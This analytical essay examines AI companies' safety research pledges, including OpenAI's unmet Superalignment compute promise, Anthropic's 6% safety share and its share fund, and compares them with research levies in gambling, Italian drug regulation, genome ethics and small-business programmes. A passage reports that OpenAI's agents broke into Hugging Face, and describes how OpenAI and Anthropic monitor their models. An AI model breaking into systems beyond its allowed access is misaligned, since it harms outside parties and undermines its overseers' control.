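Companies already pay for safety work that makes their products more profitable. For example, a coding agent sells better if it follows instructions and doesn't delete the customer's files. The size of a pledge is therefore a poor measure of its additionality, the extent to which it pays for research that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If a company already spends 15% on such work, a pledge of 20% adds at most five percentage points, and it adds nothing if the company relabels five points of existing work as safety. A quota tempts managers to stretch the definition first, because relabelling takes almost no resources, while real safety research takes people and computers away from the next model.

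A compute quota can also produce waste, because it counts processor hours, and a team that is behind on its quota in December can run the same evaluation ten times. Paying for results would avoid this, but for most safety research nobody knows how to measure the result that matters. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), states that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

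A fixed share can also be hard to staff when spending grows quickly. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, according to figures Gan takes from the company's registration statement. A 20% safety share would have grown from about $280 million a quarter to $1.1 billion. A research group that quadruples in a year has trouble training its newcomers, and some of the extra money would probably go on higher salaries and hastily chosen projects.

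A pledge of hours runs into the same limit. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers, 50 of them in safety, would need another 283 safety researchers to reach a one-third share. Many could move from capability research, since the technical skills overlap a good deal. Experienced people who can pick good questions and spot weak results are harder to find, and their number limits how many projects a laboratory can run well. The supply of such people also largely determines whether the field could absorb a third of research budgets next year.

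AI agents may ease this limit. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If agents can also run safety experiments, a company can use compute for work that researchers would otherwise do, and the main shortage will be of people who can judge the results. A share that rises over several years would still be easier to spend well than one that jumps suddenly.

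### Who gives up the compute

Compute for safety research has to come from capability research or from customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares these two sources in a model of a single laboratory during a "takeoff", the 18 months in which its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. At full speed, the laboratory gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator wants to minimise the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator may not reduce the value of the service customers get during the takeoff by more than 11.5%, or delay any capability milestone by more than a year.

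In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

learning rate = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The returns to a larger safety share diminish quickly. Raising the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it from 5% to 25% speeds up learning by about 62%.

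Taking compute for safety from customers reduces their service during the takeoff but doesn't delay any new capability. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each dangerous step. However, it also keeps the world exposed for longer at each level and makes customers wait longer for the finished system. Gan compares the two options at a point where safety has 14.8% of compute and customers have 35.2%, and finds that a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than a unit taken from customers.

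Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much customers lose by waiting. Once the takeoff ends, capability research no longer needs its compute. If customers can use all of it, their share jumps to 95%, and they lose a lot with every month of delay. If they can use none of it, their share returns to 45%, and they lose little by waiting. Gan values service by the square root of the compute behind it, and finds that customers lose less when the compute for extra safety research comes from capability research than when it comes from their own share, as long as the value of the service rises by less than about 34% at the end of the takeoff. The break-even customer share after the takeoff is therefore 35.2% × 1.34², or about 63.5%. Above that share, the extra compute should come from customers, and below it, capability research should give up some too.

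That threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute instead of 50%, it should contribute regardless of how much compute customers could use afterwards. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025 went to something other than paying customers, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. These figures include free users and internal use, so they don't establish capability research's share, but if the 2026 figure is used, Gan's rule favours taking the compute from capability research. A larger safety programme also strengthens the case for doing so, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have less compute left.

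Gan's main result is that the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% when customers pay for all the extra safety compute. In a less pessimistic version, it falls from 25% to 14%. Both results reflect the same effect, a rough halving of H, which is the total danger added up over the takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. The starting probabilities are inputs that the model can't be used to test. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

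The halving depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which is also an input. Gan chose the productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a figure that also comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan acknowledges that this makes safety research productive. The baseline also assumes that all danger ends with the takeoff. In a test where danger continues afterwards, a constant safety share under the same limit on lost service leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99.25%. The model has only one laboratory, which obeys perfectly, and a deadline stands in for its rivals, so the model can't show whether competitors would keep such a promise.

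The timing result is more useful for designing a commitment than the percentages. A constant share of 14.8% lowers the probability from 75% to 57.7%. Starting with more than a third of the laboratory's compute in safety and falling to 5% by the halfway point in capability lowers it to 51%, and customers lose no more service. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less when compute is diverted early because the models are still weaker. ptd proposes the opposite, a share that rises with capability. A rising share makes more sense if stronger models make safety research much more productive, or if the field can't absorb a large share at the start, which Gan doesn't model. According to Gan, reversing the pattern would require productivity to rise more than threefold over the takeoff, and even that might not be enough.

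### Where safety work ends

Gan's regulator can tell safety compute from capability compute, but in practice a lot of research advances both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and to sell. An interpretability tool that shows why a model made a mistake can help engineers build a better model, and an agent that automates alignment experiments can probably automate other experiments.

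Suppose a laboratory uses 54 units of compute for research that advances only capability, 10 for research that advances both capability and safety, and 4 for research that advances only safety. Safety's share of research compute is 21% if the mixed research counts as safety and 6% if it doesn't, so whether the laboratory meets a 20% pledge depends on how the mixed research is classified.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any work that advances capability at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. This strict rule suits a spending pledge fairly well, because companies have commercial reasons to do work that advances both anyway. But a company gets no credit for some of the most practical safety research, and might favour projects that look like pure safety work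 over more useful ones.

Misjudging this boundary can also raise the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model. Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work and measured how much worse a fixed rule does than one chosen with full knowledge. When safety work didn't advance capability, the loss was at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe probability under the main limit on lost service. When it did, the loss reached 5.9 points if customers could use all the freed compute. Learning in advance whether safety work advances capability would remove that loss, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not change it.

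Routine monitoring raises a different difficulty because it serves safety but is mostly not research. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded the system that watches its models during training and testing. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than updating its weights. OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026).

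That 20% is a share of the compute used by the monitored work, not of OpenAI's total compute. If the monitored work used 30 of a company's 100 units of compute, monitoring would add only 6. Those 6 units would mostly protect the company's current operations and might not produce any new knowledge. If they counted towards a research pledge, the company's safety share would rise whenever it ran more agents, even if it hired no more safety researchers. OpenAI describes its alignment research separately from its monitoring, and Dean and Larsen put safeguard classifiers, the monitors that check for misuse, on their own line in a company's accounts.

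The sensible solution is for a pledge to count developing a better monitor as research and report the cost of running it on a separate line, so that a company has no reason to cut monitoring to meet its research target. Some safety costs would still not appear in any measure of spending. In the same period OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The delay may have cost it more than the monitoring did, but it wouldn't count towards a safety research quota.

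## What AI developers have pledged and delivered

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to devote a fixed share of its resources to AI safety, and within a year it had closed the team it set up for the work. Companies have since announced far larger sums for the public good but have reserved little of that money for safety research.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI named the team Superalignment and gave it four years to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human and then run it at a very large scale. The plan depended on compute, and OpenAI set the amount at "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

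Journalists read that sentence differently. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) kept the words "to date". The South China Morning Post dropped them, which made the pledge sound like a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would acquire by 2027. Leike's comment on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount" didn't clarify which compute he meant.

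Some of the effort wasn't new either. Leike tweeted that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment. If the compute they were already using counted towards the 20%, the pledge added less than it seemed to.

OpenAI apparently never set aside the promised compute. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the Superalignment team had to get its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and received far less than 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, meaning extra processors for new projects, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team published an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

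The same source said that nobody had ever told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Such a promise is easy to postpone because the deadline is years away and nobody can say how much the safety team should have received so far, while at every quarterly meeting some product team needs processors now.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortages started. Five said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff revolted until Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortages had been there from the beginning. On either account, the team's compute depended on managers'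 goodwill, and the public pledge gave the team no enforceable claim to it.

Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then told the rest of the team, which had numbered about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's criticisms by describing an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. This change of strategy doesn't explain why the team was short of compute while it still existed, though the new approach is a respectable one and a company may change its mind over four years.

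### How good the evidence is

Most of this account rests on anonymous sources who feared losing their jobs or their shares. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, although Altman said it had never done so. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Only one source supports the claim that nobody defined the percentage. Leike wrote publicly after resigning that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which confirms the shortage but doesn't show how large it was. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

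In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Tech Brew's summary of the investigation doesn't identify who supplied the figure, and it isn't clear what the 1–2% is a share of. If it refers to all the compute OpenAI had in the team's last months, and that total had tripled since the pledge, the team would have been getting 3–6% of the July 2023 amount. That is far less than a fifth, but close to the "5% a year" that one of Kahn's sources mentioned as a possible reading.

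OpenAI maintains that it is keeping the promise. When a group of US senators asked in 2024 whether it planned to honour the commitment, OpenAI replied by letter that it had meant the compute for safety work throughout the company from the start, and not for a single team. The 2023 announcement partly supports that reading. In it, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute.

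The letter is much less convincing about what kind of work counts. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute to "superintelligence alignment", which it described as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. In the letter, OpenAI changed the purpose to "AI safety", which is broad enough to include that existing work. It also changed the four years to "a multi-year period" and gave no figure for the compute it had used so far. Altman later told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which doesn't narrow the category.

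Taken literally, the pledge doesn't fall due until July 2027. OpenAI could still meet it, and fairly cheaply, because a fifth of what it had secured in mid-2023 must be a small part of what it has now. This is a poor defence. OpenAI announced the team and the compute in a single sentence, and readers naturally took the compute to be for the team. Even if the company eventually satisfies the wording, it didn't give those researchers what it had led them and the public to expect. (The 20% that OpenAI now quotes for monitoring its models is unrelated to this pledge.)

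The New Yorker also described an older promise of resources that OpenAI had weakened by contract. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before becoming Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. The clause committed OpenAI to stop competing with any rival that came closer to safely building human-level AI, and to donate its resources to that rival. Amodei made this the top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to Amodei's notes, as Tech Brew summarises them, the final deal gave Microsoft a veto over any such merger. Microsoft, which had strong commercial reasons to refuse a merger, could therefore stop OpenAI from keeping its promise.

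### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic appears to be the only leading developer that has published how much of its research compute goes to safety. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2026, estimates that safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. It also reports the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

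The true figure could be higher than 6% because, according to IT之家, Anthropic didn't count the compute that runs its safety classifiers or work that advances safety and capability together. Dean and Larsen recommend the strict rule of excluding such work, so the 6% can't be fairly compared with a figure from a company that counts more generously.

The 6% is also a share of research and development compute only, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. If research took half of all Anthropic's compute, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the total. This is one reason not to compare the 6% with OpenAI's 20% or the New Yorker's 1–2%, which have different bases.

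News reports also disagree about what a second number, 12%, measures. IT之家 presents it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carries out, which would mean that safety gets a larger share of the automated work. EconoTimes presents it as the share of research compute that goes to all AI-driven research, so it would not be a safety figure. Both outlets agree on the 6%.

One week is weak evidence even if Anthropic measured it perfectly, because the share of compute used for safety depends on what else the company is running. Suppose safety experiments use 6 units of compute every week. Their share is 6% when all research uses 100 units, 4% when a large training run raises the total to 150, and 10% when a run ends and the total drops to 60. A year of weekly figures would show whether July was typical. Anthropic calls the measurements a prototype and acknowledges that comparisons between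 laboratories would need a common method and independent checks. It plans to let embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, monitor these figures.

Compute can also be the wrong measure of a safety commitment. Anthropic's system for reviewing its agents' actions flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends roughly the 50 most serious to human reviewers. More processors would let the company flag more transcripts, but people would still have to read the most serious ones and decide what to change.

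OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers don't appear to publish a comparable share. The closest figure is OpenAI's monitoring estimate, which measures an operating cost. Without comparable figures, it is impossible to say whether 6% is high or low for the industry.

### Shares, funds and donated compute

The largest of the newer commitments use shares instead of compute. On 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The stake would be worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation from the company's May funding round (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has also announced that its initial public offering closed (Anthropic, 2026), which makes the shares more useful to a fund because listed shares are much easier to sell than those of a private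 company.

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were the May valuation, a 50% rise would take the fund from 5% of $965 billion to 7% of about $1.45 trillion, or roughly $101 billion. The board doesn't have to add anything, so only the first 5% is a commitment.

None of the fund is earmarked for safety research. Anthropic says it keeps its safety and interpretability work inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is for other things, such as large donations to non-profits or direct payments to particular groups of people. The example Anthropic develops is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, a problem to which it had already committed $200 million. The fund could give to independent safety researchers, but the company hasn't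 promised that it will.

Anthropic's reasoning is sensible, but research that has little commercial value or might embarrass the company needs outside money. A public benefit fund would be a natural source.

The fund's independence is also in doubt. It is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. But three days after the announcement, it still hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic also says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to public benefit, but about three-quarters of that total must come from earlier pledges. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026)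 notes that the company was preparing a record-breaking share sale while the public was turning against AI. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from goodwill, which is a reason to want the terms in writing.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, made a similarly large pledge of $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", which means technical protection against harm from AI. It announced neither a split between the two areas nor a deadline for spending the money. Resilience can include ordinary cybersecurity products as well as safety research, so the total gives little indication of how much safety researchers will get.

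The sums that are definitely for safety research are much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. The fund makes grants to independent researchers. In mid-2026, Anthropic was spending $10 million on compute and infrastructure about every four hours.

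NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI processors, has pledged $250 million of compute for safety research in the UK. This is 25 times the initial size of the AI Safety Fund, and it addresses a shortage of compute among researchers outside the large companies. The pledge may cost NVIDIA much less than $250 million if the figure reflects what customers would pay for the same computing time. It doesn't include access to any company's closed models.

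| Commitment | Size | Main conditions | Reserved for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge (2023) | 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 | Four years, with no yearly minimum | All of it, but OpenAI now defines safety broadly |
| AI Safety Fund (2023) | Just over $10 million at the start | Grants to independent researchers | All of it |
| OpenAI Foundation (2025) | $25 billion | No deadline announced at the start | An unspecified part of the money for resilience |
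| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (2026) | 5% of shares, about $48 billion at the May valuation | Needs stockholders' approval, and the board decides on increases | None |
| NVIDIA's pledge | $250 million | Compute instead of cash | All of it |

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, the same month as the Superalignment announcement, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and others joined later. One commitment was to prioritise research on the risks that AI poses to society, including bias and threats to privacy. The companies didn't specify an amount or share of resources for this research, or set a deadline.

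In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric covering all the White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where most scored zero.

Companies scored well in the study if they published a lot about their safety work, whatever share of their resources it received, so OpenAI could come first despite what happened to Superalignment. A low score may reflect secrecy more than neglect, especially on security, where a company has some reason not to describe its defences. The research commitment was so loose that a company could publish a few papers and argue that it had complied, and no outsider could have calculated a shortfall.

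## Research levies and set-asides in other fields

The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to prioritise research on AI's risks, but did not commit to spending a particular amount. Similarly, British gambling companies' licences for years required them to give money annually for research, education or treatment related to gambling harm, but each company decided how much. In April 2025 the government replaced these contributions with a compulsory levy. Schemes in Italy and the United States are old enough to have results. Italy charges drug companies to fund independent clinical trials, and the United States reserves fixed shares of public research budgets for the ethics of genetics and for small businesses.

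### British gambling before and after the levy

Under the voluntary system, gambling operators chose how much to give and to whom, provided that the recipient did or supported relevant work, according to the British government's guidance page *Statutory gambling levy* (2025). The licence conditions set no minimum, so some operators complied by giving only a token sum.

Vixio's *UK Gambling Act Review* reports that the gambling industry gave 0.1% of profits through the charity GambleAware, while the largest operators separately gave 1% of their gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings paid out). In February 2025 a minister told Parliament that these contributions had been the sector's only source of funding and had established a national support network for people with gambling problems (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But companies can cut such payments whenever they like, which makes it hard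 to plan a ten-year research programme around them.

Britain's gambling levy took effect on 6 April 2025. Each operator pays a percentage of its gross gambling yield from the previous year. The rate is 1.1% for online operators, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, 0.2% for bingo halls and adult arcades, and 0.1% for a few other categories. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, collects the money by 1 October each year and pursues anyone who doesn't pay. Public bodies then spend a fixed 50% on treatment, 30% on prevention and 20% on research. Nearly all of the research money goes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder.

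In February, the minister described the levy as a £100 million investment. By December it had raised just under £120 million, subject to final checks, according to a later ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament. Research therefore gets a little under £24 million from the first year.

Not all of that £120 million is new money, because the levy replaced contributions that companies were already making. An online casino with a yield of £100 million last year now owes £1.1 million. If it used to give £1,000, almost all of that is new, but if it used to give 1% of its yield, the levy adds only £100,000. Some large bookmakers might owe less than they used to give. A company that earned half its yield in betting shops and half online would owe 0.8%, compared with the 1% that Vixio reports for the biggest operators. The levy's main effect may therefore have been to make the companies that gave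 least pay about the same share of their yield as the most generous already did.

The levy also changed who decides how to spend the money. Operators can no longer choose the recipient or give their whole contribution to education or treatment and nothing to research, as they could under the old rule. The government said in its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* of the levy that it wanted "increased, trusted and sustainable funding". Fixing the shares and having public bodies spend the money do at least as much for trust as the higher rates do. Some arguments about influence remain. According to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*, critics objected that UKRI's rules still left room for researchers to work with organisations that the gambling industry funds.

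Of the four schemes, this one comes closest to testing voluntary against compulsory payment, since the industry and the purpose stayed the same. It is a good test of whether companies pay, but it will be a much poorer test of whether compulsion produces better research, because the government changed who spends the money at the same time as it changed the payers' obligations. It is too early for findings. UKRI's first calls were for a coordination centre, research partnerships and rapid reviews of existing evidence.

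### Italy's charge on drug promotion

A 2003 law requires drug companies operating in Italy to pay 5% of their annual promotional spending into a fund at the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA). AIFA's *Independent clinical research* explains that the agency uses part of the fund for trials that companies have little reason to run, such as comparisons between competing medicines and studies of rare diseases. AIFA issues the calls for proposals and selects the winners.

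A levy on promotional spending is politically convenient because few people object to taxing drug advertising, but the research budget falls whenever companies advertise less. *La ricerca indipendente?* (Tognaccini, 2016), an article in an Italian pharmaceutical magazine, reported that AIFA's money for independent trials dropped from about €35 million in 2005 to less than €10 million in 2009. Sandra Petraglia, who ran AIFA's research office, told the magazine that the percentage and the way AIFA divided the fund hadn't changed, and that the total followed the companies' promotional spending.

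This can hardly be the whole explanation. If AIFA's share was constant, promotional spending would have had to fall by more than 70% in four years. The calls for proposals also became irregular.

AIFA issued calls every year from 2005 to 2008, then another that some sources date to 2009 and others to 2010. The next was in 2012, but AIFA didn't publish the list of winners until March 2016. Calls followed in 2016, 2017 and 2018. According to an AIFA press release (2019), it assessed 368 proposals for the 2017 call and funded 12, for €7.67 million, so there was no shortage of willing researchers. AIFA seems to have issued no general call after 2018 until 2025, when its president spoke of restarting them.

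The first 2025 call was for research on rare diseases. A 2021 law had added money to the fund for this purpose, but researchers could not apply until June 2025. AIFA selected 19 projects, worth €17.55 million, in June 2026. It was then still checking the 107 proposals for its second 2025 call, which offered €20 million for work on antibiotic resistance and precision medicine. In May 2026 its research office still described the calls as periodic but impossible to schedule.

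Italy has had a compulsory charge for more than twenty years without a reliable supply of research grants. A levy guarantees that money comes in, but not that it will be spent on time.

#### What the trials produced

The early calls gave almost €100 million to 207 projects, according to GIMBE (2015), an Italian foundation for evidence-based medicine. GIMBE and AIFA later followed up all of them. By January 2016, researchers had completed 124 and abandoned 44, while 36 were still running and 3 had never started. Of the completed studies, 22 had no published results, so about half of the funded projects (102) were both completed and published. On average, 515 days passed between the approval of a grant and the start of the study.

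GIMBE classed €9.6 million spent on abandoned studies as waste, and another €4.7 million spent on completed but unpublished studies as potential waste. Together these make up roughly 14% of the funding. Tognaccini cites this alongside an estimate, from a campaign associated with *The Lancet*, that 85% of medical research funding is wasted. The two percentages aren't comparable, because GIMBE counted only projects that gave the scientific community no results, while the 85% also includes research with a poor question or method.

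Traversa, Masiero and colleagues (2016), in *Italian program for independent research on drugs*, looked more closely at the rare-disease projects. Of the 62 projects started, 39 (63%) had led to a published article by November 2015, with a median time from contract to publication of 74 months. That is slow, but the publication rate isn't bad for medicine. In a study they cite of 894 trials in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 59% had a full publication after a median of 11.6 years.

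Traversa and colleagues also classified what the 39 articles found. Four reported potential breakthroughs, twelve gave a firm answer for or against an existing treatment, and the other 23 offered promising results that needed confirmation. At least one result led directly to a change in care, when AIFA allowed the national health service to provide low-dose rituximab to every patient with the condition studied. The clinical ratings deserve more caution than the publication counts, which are easy to check. The team based the ratings on the conclusions of the researchers who had run the trials, and Traversa had helped to manage the AIFA programme.

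Some of the trials would very probably not have happened without this funding. One randomised trial of 251 patients with severe haemophilia compared two versions of factor VIII, a clotting protein used to treat the disease. Some patients develop antibodies that stop the treatment from working. The rate of this complication was 87% higher with the recombinant version, made by genetic engineering, than with the much cheaper version made from donated blood plasma. A company selling the recombinant version would have had little reason to pay for that comparison.

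Another of the four breakthroughs is harder to credit to the levy. The charity Telethon was already supporting a gene therapy for a severe inherited immune disorder, and AIFA's money extended the trial to more patients. The treatment worked well, and Telethon reached an agreement with a drug company to develop it. The levy may have produced that result sooner or made it more convincing, but the research would have existed without it.

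The fall in non-commercial trials after the calls became irregular is weaker evidence. The number of trials dropped by 38% between 2008 and 2012, which Tognaccini links to the lack of money. But according to GIMBE, researchers in Italy got approval for 1,381 non-commercial trials in those years, so AIFA's programme paid for only a small part of them. Other causes must have contributed to a decline that large.

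### The genome project's ethics budget

In October 1988, James Watson, the first head of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced at a press conference that part of the project's budget would pay for research on its effects on society. The project raised serious concerns because employers and insurers might use genetic tests against people, and American states had earlier run mass sterilisation programmes in the name of eugenics. Scholars call the resulting field ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications".

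The NIH genome centre set aside 3% of its budget at first and 5% from 1991. The Department of Energy, its American partner in the Human Genome Project, set aside 3% after Senator Al Gore confronted one of its officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress required the NIH centre by law to set aside "not less than 5 percent" of its budget, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The centre, now the National Human Genome Research Institute, holds back part of its own appropriation and awards it as grants, with no outside payer or collector.

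The programme has received its money, and its funding has grown with the institute, from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in fiscal year 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The institute now applies the 5% to its extramural budget, which funds outside researchers and excludes the institute's own laboratories and administration. The 2023 figure implies an extramural budget of about $470 million.

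The Department of Energy funded its share voluntarily, with no such legal minimum, and eventually closed its ethics programme. The department might have lost interest anyway, because genetics was never its main business. Still, the share that Congress protected has lasted more than thirty years.

Most of this research probably would not have happened without the programme. Dolan and colleagues write that before it began there was "virtually no literature" on how to think about the social effects of a new technology, apart from some narrow assessments and sociological studies. They describe thousands of articles and books since then, and successive generations of trained specialists. All three authors receive salary support from the programme, so they aren't neutral judges, but it is difficult to see who else would have funded a field of this size.

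However, the grants displaced some other research. Bioethicists worried early on that they would draw scholars away from other pressing problems in medicine. If a philosopher who would have studied access to hospitals writes about genetic privacy instead, the new paper on genetics replaces one on hospitals. Counting publications in the funded field does not measure this loss.

#### Scholarship and policy

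Critics of ELSI usually complain that it produced a lot of scholarship with little influence on policy. Some suspected that this was the intention. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the programme's working group, reported that Watson had once spoken of wanting a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Other observers described the set-aside as a political tax that Watson paid so that the sequencing could continue undisturbed.

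The working group had some influence at first. It ran task forces on privacy and insurance, and the insurance recommendations reached the White House team drafting health care reform in the early 1990s. Congress didn't pass that reform, but a 1996 law stopped health insurers from treating a genetic test result as a pre-existing condition when the person wasn't ill.

In the same year the working group fell out with the institute. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned, accusing the institute of interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied silencing the group but said its autonomy had to be limited because it wasn't a free-standing commission. An outside review followed, and by 1997 the working group no longer existed. The advisers who replaced it mostly reviewed grants and suggested research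 priorities.

Dolan and colleagues offer two readings of this. Collins may have removed a group that had become inconvenient, or the review may simply have moved policy work to other government committees better placed to do it. The second reading has some support, because several such committees began work in the following years, but Dolan and colleagues note that few of them were truly independent of NIH either. Under both readings, the 5% floor protected the research grants, which continued without difficulty, but it did not protect the independence of the advisory body that could turn research into policy, and that body disappeared.

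Later advisers acknowledged the gap in 2005, writing that a grant programme inside the federal government was "statutorily not capable" of effectively presenting specific policy recommendations to Congress or the country. Admirers of the programme nevertheless credit it with contributing to the 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's ruling against gene patents held by Myriad Genetics. Many other people and organisations worked on both, and nobody has measured how much the ELSI research contributed.

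The programme may also have left gaps in the subjects it covered. A review in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical or economic analyses among the programme's grants. Dolan and colleagues suspect that an updated review would find more gaps, especially in work critical of genome science.

### The American small-business set-aside

The largest of these schemes, the US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, is unrelated to safety or ethics. Since 1982, it has required federal agencies to reserve part of their research money for small companies. A smaller companion programme, STTR, funds joint work between small companies and research institutions. Together they have put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 businesses, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026).

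A US federal agency with an extramural research budget of at least $100 million must set aside 3.2% of it for the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, and one with at least $1 billion must set aside another 0.45% for the Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) program. Each agency spends its own share, and the Small Business Administration monitors them all. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) reports that agencies committed $4.4 billion to SBIR awards and $662 million to STTR awards in fiscal year 2022.

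The amount an agency must set aside for SBIR and STTR depends on what counts as extramural. Suppose an agency has a research budget of $2 billion and spends $800 million of it in its own laboratories. Its extramural budget is $1.2 billion, so it owes $38.4 million for SBIR and $5.4 million for STTR. If it reclassifies $300 million of outside contracts as internal work, its extramural budget falls to $900 million. It then owes $28.8 million for SBIR and nothing for STTR, because it has dropped below the $1 billion threshold. The total it owes falls by $15 million, even though it still pays for the same research.

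Agencies have not always spent the required share, even though it is a legal duty and they have published budgets and outside auditors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2013 that eight of the eleven agencies in SBIR had not consistently spent the required share between 2006 and 2011, when the rate was 2.5%. It also found that many agencies' reports lacked required detail about how they had calculated the base. The shortfalls may not have been deliberate, since agencies learn their final budgets late and can easily miss a percentage by accident.

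#### Did the grants cause anything?

The small-business programme has much better evidence on additionality than the other schemes. Simply comparing companies that won grants with those that didn't would be misleading, because the winners were probably stronger to begin with. Sabrina Howell's 2017 paper *Financing Innovation* avoids this problem by using Department of Energy officials' rankings of applicants to compare companies just above the funding line with those just below it. These companies are very similar, so the grant is the most likely cause of any later differences between them.

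Howell found that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital and also increased its patents and revenue. The effects were strongest in companies that had trouble raising money. Howell concluded that the grants more likely worked by paying for prototypes, which let companies test whether their technology was viable, than by advertising a company's quality to investors.

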